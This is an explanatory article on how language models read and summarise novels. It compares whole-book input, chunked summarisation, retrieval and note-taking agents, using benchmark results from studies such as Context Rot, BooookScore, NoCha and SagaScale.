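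The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one example, the model is given x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it correctly works out that x2 is 100, but three steps later its output lists x2 as unknown and x3 as impossible to find. In a summary of a novel, a similar error might be a false conclusion drawn from events that the model had reported correctly.

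In a stricter version, the software excluded the filler from the attention calculation. With 30,000 excluded tokens, Llama and a small model from Mistral still lost between 8 and 50 percentage points, depending on the task. Dilution cannot explain this, because the filler received no weight and only added distance between the facts and the question. In another version, the spaces came first and the facts came right before the question. Scores still fell by up to 20 points, although the facts were as close to the question as in the original problem. In this version, though, the spaces could take some of the attention.

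The paper's title is therefore slightly overstated, because no version removed both the distance and the extra tokens. Llama represents position by the distances between tokens, so if the software excluded filler placed before both the facts and the question, the model's calculation would be almost identical to that for the short prompt, and the score should barely change. The experiments still show that distance and harmless-looking filler can each hurt performance.

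The larger models did much better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics problems and about 3 points or less on the other three tasks. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 points on three tasks and improved on the fourth.

As a simple remedy, Du and colleagues also had the model first recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only those facts. On mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions from RULER. The method works only if the model can find the relevant facts, which is often the hard part with a novel.

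### Passages that almost answer the question

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) provides the clearest evidence on which kinds of error a long text produces. It covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma makes a retrieval database, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly, but it published the code so others can repeat the experiments.

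In one question, Chroma asked models for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate. The answer hidden in the text was to write every week. Chroma then added similar sentences, such as one about a professor's advice and one about some of the classmate's advice that the author no longer believed in. One added sentence lowered the scores, four lowered them further, and their effect grew with the length of the text. GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to say they could find no answer.

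The same difficulty can therefore cause a hallucination in one model and something like an omission in another. This difficulty is probably common in novels, where the same people keep meeting in the same houses.

The position of the hidden fact made no notable difference in Chroma's search test, which tried 11 positions in the text. Unexpectedly, all 18 models did better on average when the sentences around the fact were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Chroma does not know why. If the effect carries over to fiction, tests that use jumbled text may overstate how well models would do on a real novel.

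Chroma also asked models to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and after 500 to 750 words the Gemini models typically began to insert words that were not in the prompt. The task is artificial, but it shows that producing a long answer can cause errors even when the model has nothing to interpret.

### Training on shorter texts

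A model may handle a novel badly because it has trained little on texts of that length. MPT-30B, one of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, first trained on one trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048, then on another 50 billion in sequences of 8,192. Veličković and colleagues saw the effect of a short training length in a small experiment, where they trained an attention head to pick the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention weights were sharply focused at those lengths, but spread out until they were almost equal as the researchers kept doubling the number of items.

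Gollapudi and colleagues trained their model with 256 documents at a time, and its performance collapsed when the input was about ten times as long as in training. Du and colleagues also think that training caused the losses in performance they found, because models learn mostly from examples in which the facts and the question are close together.

This explanation is more hopeful than dilution because developers can address the problem without redesigning the model. Pham and colleagues' model, for example, became much better at judging claims about novels after training on similar claims. Training can also reduce dilution, since a model can learn to give relevant tokens higher scores. It is unclear how much the explanation applies to the leading models of 2026, because their developers publish little about the length of their training texts.

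### Facts that change during the story

Facts change over the course of a novel. Elizabeth Bennet is at Longbourn, then at Netherfield, then back at Longbourn, and the earlier statements remain in the text after they stop being true. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* suggests why keeping track of the current fact could be harder than ignoring filler. In its artificial sequences, a layer can learn to filter out irrelevant tokens, but outdated values look just like the current one and compete with it for attention. A model could therefore make mistakes when values change more often than they did in training.

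There is little direct evidence from stories. Hamilton and colleagues asked models for characters' last known locations, but their scoring makes the low results hard to interpret. Perhaps the closest substitute is Chroma's test on chat histories, which has 306 questions about facts that changed, about time, or about information from several conversations. Every model did better with only the relevant parts of the chat, about 300 tokens, than with the full history of about 113,000. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, and it wrongly replied that the history did not give the dates.

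Questions about changed facts were generally the easiest of the three kinds. Questions about time were the hardest when models answered directly, but only the second hardest when models reasoned first. These results suggest that placing events in time is a bigger problem than tracking updates. But a character in a novel may move dozens of times, which makes updating much harder than in a typical chat.

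### How much the leading models have improved

The leading models now perform about equally well at finding one planted fact, so developers have turned to harder tests. In GraphWalks, which OpenAI published in 2025, the prompt contains a large network of points named with random codes, and the model has to follow the links between them. In the breadth-first task, the model starts at one point and finds the points it can reach in a certain number of steps. In the parents task, it only has to list the points that link directly to a given point.

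Agentpedia, a website about AI models, quotes F1 scores (out of 100) from a report Anthropic published in June 2026.

| Breadth-first task | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |

jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, gives the same figures for a million tokens and adds that those for Mythos 5 are averages of five runs at the highest effort setting. Mythos 5 lost about 12 points between the two lengths and Opus 4.8 about 18. Some of this loss would probably occur even if length did no harm at all, because a longer prompt contains a larger network and therefore a harder problem, as Chroma points out. On the parents task, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 with a million tokens. It could therefore look up direct links almost perfectly in a text longer than *War and Peace*, and had trouble mainly when it had to follow several links in a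 row.

This is a large improvement on the models that struggled with a few thousand tokens in 2023. Anthropic also says Claude Fable 5 can stay focused across millions of tokens in long tasks, though this comes partly from notes the model writes for itself. GraphWalks tests models on a network of random codes, which has no characters, motives or flashbacks. Opus 4.8 did well on it with 256,000 tokens, but its answers to Saifullah and colleagues' questions about serialised fiction got much worse when a much shorter prompt included extra chapters.

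## What splitting the text repairs and what it costs

Splitting a novel keeps each prompt short, which reduces the problems that come with length. But a program or a model then has to combine the separate answers, and connections between the pieces can get lost. Whether splitting helps overall depends on the task, the model and how the answers are combined.

### How to summarise a novel in pieces

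*BooookScore* sets out the two usual methods step by step. Hierarchical merging works like this:

1. Cut the book into pieces of about equal length, each ending at the end of a sentence.
2. Have the model summarise every piece separately.
3. Put as many consecutive summaries into one prompt as will fit, along with the preceding merged summary if there is one, and have the model merge them.
4. Repeat step 3 with the merged summaries until only one is left.

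Incremental updating goes through the book in order:

1. Have the model summarise the first piece.
2. Give it this summary and the next piece, and have it update the summary.
3. If the summary has grown past a set length, have the model compress it in a separate request.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the book.

The compression step is necessary because models keep adding to a running summary and rarely remove anything.

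A novel of 150,000 tokens, for example, splits into 74 pieces of up to 2,048 tokens each. If the summary of a piece has 300 tokens and a merged summary has 900, twenty piece summaries take up 6,000 tokens. In a context window of 8,000 tokens, which GPT-4 had in 2023, the remaining 2,000 are just enough for the preceding merged summary, the instructions and the answer.

| Step | Requests | Tokens in | Tokens out | Discarded |
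|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the pieces | 74 | 150,000 | 22,200 | 85% |
| Merge up to 20 summaries at a time | 4 | 22,200 | 3,600 | 84% |
| Merge the last four | 1 | 3,600 | 800 | 78% |

Hierarchical merging therefore takes 79 requests and produces three levels of summaries. A 2,048-token piece gets 300 tokens in its first summary, an average of about 49 after the first merge, and 11 (about eight words) in the final summary, so most scenes have to be left out.

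Incremental updating takes 74 requests for the same novel, plus up to 73 for compression. In each update, the model must reduce a 900-token summary and 2,048 tokens of new text to about 900 tokens, so it discards 69 per cent. The updates have to run one after another, whereas the 74 requests in the first step of hierarchical merging can run at once. With pieces of 88,000 tokens, the novel would need only three requests for hierarchical merging, or two updates for incremental updating.

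*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), which is about merging search results, notes that each merge can introduce a hallucination or lose information. In the example, hierarchical merging rewrites material from the first piece twice, while incremental updating rewrites it 73 times. This suggests that incremental updating should do more damage to the early chapters. But the damage also depends on how much each rewrite condenses its input, and a merge has to condense more than an update does.

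Researchers still use both methods, even though context windows are no longer small enough to require them. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), which tests summaries of particular aspects of a book, uses them with pieces of 2,048 tokens.

### Coherence and detail

*BooookScore* compared the two methods on 100 recent books averaging 190,000 tokens. GPT-4 summarised each book both ways. Four experienced proofreaders read the summaries without the books, marked every passage that confused them and wrote down what they wanted to know. They marked 840 passages in the incremental summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The table gives the number of errors per 100 sentences.

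| Type of error | Incremental | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| A person, object or place lacks an explanation | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| An event lacks important details | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| A reason or motive is missing | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| The story jumps in time or perspective | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| The same information appears twice | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| A detail has no bearing on the plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Two statements contradict each other | 1.0 | 1.0 |
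| The language is wrong or ambiguous | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The first three types are omissions that leave a visible gap. For example, one summary mentioned "a mysterious man" and never explained who he was. Someone who has not read the book cannot notice that a whole subplot is missing, so the true number of omissions must be higher.

The researchers then had GPT-4 look for the same eight types of error, one sentence at a time. A summary's score is the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 found no errors. People agreed with 78 per cent of the errors GPT-4 flagged and 80 per cent of those the proofreaders had marked.

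| Model | Size of pieces in tokens | Hierarchical | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |

Larger pieces made almost no difference to hierarchical merging but removed Claude 2's problem with incremental updating. A book of average length needs 92 updates with the small pieces and only two with the large ones, so the repeated rewriting probably made the incremental summaries incoherent.

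The proofreaders considered more than coherence when choosing between summaries. They compared 100 pairs and found the incremental summary more detailed in 83 and the merged one in 11. They preferred the merged summary's structure in 59 pairs and the incremental summary's in 35. Overall, they were almost evenly split, choosing the merged summary 54 times and the incremental one 44 times.

A high score also doesn't measure whether a summary is true or complete. Janika Oza's *A History of Burning* follows several generations of a family. Claude 2, which summarized the novel in pieces of 88,000 tokens, left out the story of the entire first generation. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which worked from small pieces, instead wrote vague, repetitive sentences about the characters' resilience.

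In a small side experiment, GPT-4 summarised science fiction stories of 4,000 to 6,000 words, both in a single request and by incremental updating with pieces of 256 or 512 tokens. The single-request summaries shared slightly more word sequences with summaries written by people, scoring 14.9 against 13.2 and 13.7. The researchers also found the single-request summary of one story, William Tenn's *Venus Is a Man's World*, more coherent. Splitting seems to make summaries slightly worse when a text is short enough for a model to handle well.

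### When the exchange pays off

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) distinguishes three sources of error. The first is that a model makes more mistakes as its input gets longer, which splitting the text reduces. Splitting creates the other two, because one piece may lack information found in another and the step that combines the answers can go wrong.

The benefit of splitting depends on how fast mistakes increase with the length of the text. If they increase in proportion to length, a model that makes ten mistakes on a whole novel makes one on each tenth of it, and splitting doesn't reduce the total. If they increase with the square of the length, each tenth has a hundredth of the mistakes, so the total falls from ten to one. The study concludes that mistakes can increase faster than in proportion to length, in which case splitting helps.

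Splitting also has advantages that do not depend on length. A program that sends one request per chapter ensures that the model processes every chapter, and it keeps track of the chapters' order and which chapter each answer came from. These guarantees are lost once a model merges the answers into continuous prose, because it can then drop a chapter or swap two events. The Story Ribbons pipeline avoids this by storing a separate record for each scene.

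Pham and colleagues provide good evidence that working from chapters makes answers easier to trace. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write true and false claims about novels for training, using two methods. In the first, the model received the whole book. In the second, called CLIPPER, it outlined each chapter separately, listing the characters and five to seven major events, then wrote the claims from these outlines and a short summary of the book. The outlines were about a tenth as long as the novels. The researchers checked 52 claims from the whole-book method and 66 from CLIPPER, all about the same six books.

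| Problem | From the whole book | From outlines |
|---|---|---|
| The claim or its true-or-false label is wrong | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| The explanation cites the wrong chapters | 28.9% | 4.6% |
| The claim repeats another | 17.3% | 3.0% |
| The claim gives away where to look | 15.4% | 0% |
| No problem | 26.9% | 83.3% |

The outlines made a large difference overall but hardly changed accuracy, with six wrong claims in each version. The largest improvement was in citing the right chapters, because the outlines label every event with its chapter and the model only has to copy the label. CLIPPER also included an extra check by GPT-4o, which removed only 2.4 per cent of the original claims.

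In the same project, Pham and colleagues trained small models on 16,000 of these claims, each with the full text of the book. Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 27.9 to 76.0 per cent on new claims made from outlines, but only from 16.5 to 32.2 per cent on NoCha, where guessing scores 25. The researchers think the gain was smaller on NoCha because its human-written claims often involve small details, which outlines leave out. An outline will not help a user who asks about such details either.

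However, a small model trained only on claims that each concern a single chapter scored about four points higher than one trained on claims that connect chapters, even when the test claims connected chapters. Pham and colleagues suggest that models of this size cannot yet learn much from the harder claims that connect chapters.

### An easy question and a hard one

Suppose a model has never encountered *Pride and Prejudice* and receives it one chapter at a time. The user asks what reasons Mr Collins gives when he proposes to Elizabeth. Chapter 19 contains the whole answer: a clergyman should set an example by marrying, marriage will make him happier, and Lady Catherine de Bourgh has advised it. The other 60 chapters add little, and the program can discard the model's answers about them. Splitting also removes a source of confusion, because Darcy's two proposals to Elizabeth are in other chapters.

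Now the user asks why Wickham did not become a clergyman. In chapter 16, Wickham tells Elizabeth that Darcy refused him a church post that Darcy's father had intended for him. Nothing in the chapter disproves this, so the model may record it as a fact. In chapter 35, Darcy explains in a letter that Wickham gave up his claim to the post for £3,000 and asked for it again about three years later, when he was short of money. The program has two incompatible answers. A model that merges them without the original chapters has no way to identify one as a liar's account, unless the first answer attributed the claim to Wickham.

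Incremental updating should work better, because the model has its summary of the earlier chapters when it reaches the letter, but only if that summary still mentions the church post. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) uses a running summary to help a model write long novels. Its prompt includes instructions to preserve relationships, the timeline and unresolved threads, and to compress earlier matters that are settled. These instructions are reasonable, but a model reading a novel cannot know what is settled. By chapter 33, Wickham's grievance may seem settled, but Elizabeth confronts Darcy with it in the next chapter.

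A similar problem comes up in a NoCha claim about *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*. According to the claim, none of the writers on the train joined an excursion to a gorge, because they had to stay for a festival event. This is false, although the passage about the excursion seems to confirm it. Juliet, one of the passengers who went, is also a writer, and the novel later reveals that the festival had originally invited her. Claude 3 Opus accepted the claim even though it had the whole book and could have connected the two passages.

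Checking a finished summary involves the same difficulty. *LongNovel* combines the summaries of consecutive parts of a book, and finding errors in the result requires comparing chapters, not just looking up single facts.

The Story Ribbons team found it difficult to match different names for the same character. This matching can also require the whole book, so it brings back part of the problem that splitting was meant to avoid.

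Mistakes can also pass upwards from one level of summaries to the next. Adding key sentences from the book to the summaries worked best of the remedies Ou and Lapata tried. Replacing the summaries with passages from the book raised the scores for agreement with the text, but they found that the summaries were important for covering the whole story. Having the model cite its sources while summarizing worked least well, because accurate citation was difficult for the model.

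### Searching the novel

Retrieval also keeps prompts short, but it leaves out most of the book. Karpinska and colleagues tested it on NoCha by giving GPT-4o the 5, 25 or 50 excerpts that best matched the words of a claim. The excerpts averaged 285 words, and 50 of them made up about 17 per cent of a book. The table gives the percentage of pairs GPT-4o got right.

| Evidence needed | 5 excerpts | 25 excerpts | 50 excerpts |
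|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 46.7% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| A longer passage | 22.9% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| Distant parts of the book | 25.9% | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| All pairs that every commercial model judged | 28.9% | 46.5% | 51.0% |

With the whole book, GPT-4o scored 58.2 per cent on the pairs in the bottom row. With 50 excerpts it scored about seven points lower, which was still slightly better than any other model did with the whole book.

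GPT-4o tended to reject claims when evidence was missing. With five excerpts, it accepted only 34 per cent of the true claims but rejected 90 per cent of the false ones. With 50, the figures were 66 and 80 per cent. Karpinska and colleagues attribute the poor results on global reasoning partly to the order of the excerpts, which the software sorted by how well they matched the claim. Putting them back in story order would be an easy improvement.

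In SagaScale, Du and colleagues compared retrieval with whole-book input on a larger scale. In the simple search, the model received the three 512-token passages closest in meaning to the question. In the agent-led search, the model wrote its own queries, looked at the results and could search up to eight times before answering. The table covers only novels that fitted in each model's context window, so results can be compared within a row but not between rows. The last column gives the share of whole-novel answers that the software could not read because the model did not follow the required format.

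| Model | Simple search | Agent-led search | Whole novel | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 49.5% | 64.8% | 74.3% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 53.5% | 65.9% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.8% | 53.3% | 63.6% | 0.6% |
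| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 51.4% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 13.9% |
| o1 | 55.6% | 64.4% | 51.7% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% | 2.2% |
| o4-mini | 57.1% | 64.1% | 49.5% | 15.2% |

Formatting failures may explain why o1 scored much lower with the whole novel than with an agent-led search. If the unreadable answers counted as wrong, o1 was right in 75 per cent of the answers that the software could read (51.7 / 68.9), and Claude Sonnet 4 was right in about 75 per cent. Both figures are well above the models' scores with a search. The prompt gave the format before the novel and only the question after it, so the models had to follow an instruction from hundreds of pages earlier. Repeating the instruction at the end might have prevented many of these failures. It would probably not have been enough for o4-mini, which was right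 in only 58 per cent of its readable answers.

With simple search, strong and weak models scored about the same, because none could answer from passages that the search had missed. Agent-led search solved 73 per cent of the questions that no model had answered correctly with simple search. It works best with models that search again when they need to, instead of answering too early. Suppose each search leads to a correct answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *e*, and otherwise the model searches again. With no limit on searches, the model ends up right with probability *a* / (*a* + *e*). If *a* is 20 per cent and *e* is 5 per cent, that is 80 per cent. For a model that answers too early and has an *e* of 20 per cent, it is only 50 per cent.

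Searching the novel does not remove the effect of length either. With an agent-led search, accuracy was 5.5 points lower on novels of all lengths than on those under 128,000 tokens. The difference was 6.3 points when the model was given the whole novel. A longer novel contains more passages that resemble the right one.

### Search and the order of the story

An ordinary search finds passages with similar meaning and ignores when events happen in the story. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Living the Novel*, where they built software that lets readers talk to a novel's characters at a chosen point in the plot. A question about a character's early motives might retrieve a passage about the character's last act, and the character would then reveal the ending.

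To solve this, they had a model extract the people, places, relationships and events from the novel and label each with its time in the story. When a reader picks a moment, the software discards everything later before the model answers. They tested this on *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* with 100 questions about future events, which a character should not be able to answer. The complete system handled 91 per cent correctly, and a version with the time filter but no special training for the characters handled 87 per cent. GPT-4o and the versions with an ordinary search handled 27 to 42 per cent.

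A character who claimed to know nothing would get a perfect score on this test. But the complete system also scored higher than the others for accurate knowledge, so it was not just refusing to answer. The bigger limitation is that the researchers tried only one novel, which has a fairly simple timeline. The filter depends on the labels, so if the model misplaces an event in a novel with many flashbacks, the filter will hide that event at the wrong times.

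Splitting by chapter is a simpler way to filter the text. Someone who wants to know what Elizabeth believes about Wickham at the Netherfield ball can give the model only the chapters up to the ball. This prevents spoilers from the text, though not from what the model memorised about the novel in training.

### Models that take notes

Agent-led search is also limited, because the results of every search accumulate in the context window. MEMENTO, a version of Qwen3-8B that Zhang and colleagues trained to take notes, avoids this by recording its findings, mistakes and next steps before the software clears the window. This method resembles incremental updating, except that the notes contain only what matters for one question.

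The researchers first had GLM-5.3 answer questions about novels by searching, then add notes to its successful attempts. Qwen3-8B learned to imitate about 6,000 of these examples, then practised on its own and received rewards for correct answers and sensible notes. It scored 66.3 per cent after both stages and 42.4 per cent after imitation alone. After practice alone it scored 57.5 per cent, because it stopped taking notes almost at once. Letting the model trained in both stages retry answers it was unsure of raised its score to 67.8 per cent.

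| Model and method | Correct answers | Cost of 4,708 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, whole book | 74.3% | $1,270 |
| GLM-5.3, search | 69.3% | $448 |
| MEMENTO | 67.8% | $48 |
| GPT-5.5, whole book | 56.7% | $2,577 |
| Qwen3-8B without the training, search | 36.9% | $37 |
| GPT-5.5, search | 13.1% | $2,606 |

GLM-5.3, given the whole book, is 6.5 points more accurate than MEMENTO but costs 27 cents per question instead of about one cent. Many users with thousands of questions would accept the lower accuracy.

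GPT-5.5 scored 13.1 per cent, but only 21 per cent of its attempts produced an answer in the required format. Zhang and colleagues put its accuracy at 57.1 per cent after correcting for this, so the low score does not mean that it understands novels badly. It also never took a note, so it lost its findings whenever the software cleared the context window. A method that relies on notes can fail completely with a strong model that has not learned to take them.

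### Choosing a method

The table gives the choice that the results favour for each task.

| Task | Leading model, and the novel fits | Smaller model, or the novel does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the plot | Whole novel | Hierarchical merging, with key sentences from the book |
| List of scenes or events | One request per chapter, with the answers kept separate | The same |
| Question about one scene | The relevant chapter, if known | The relevant chapter, or a search |
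| Question that connects distant chapters | Whole novel | Agent-led search |
| What a character knows at a certain point | The chapters up to that point | A search limited to those chapters |

The evidence is strongest for questions that connect distant chapters. In the SagaScale table, seven models gave unreadable answers less than 3 per cent of the time, and six of them did best when given the whole novel. The exception, GPT-4.1 mini, did about equally badly with all three methods. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones should need search even less when the novel fits in their context window.

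The recommendation for plot summaries is less certain, because none of these studies had a leading model of late 2026 summarise the same novels both whole and in pieces. The case for whole-book input rests on the good coverage by GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on the damage that merging did to older models' summaries. If an omission would be a serious problem, a user can also ask for a summary of each chapter and check these for important events missing from the whole-book summary.

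The methods can also be combined. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) puts summaries of successive blocks of a book before the passages a search has found. The model then has an outline of the whole plot and the exact wording of the passages most likely to matter. A model asked about Wickham's career might learn from the outline that Darcy later disputes his story, even if the search found only chapter 16.
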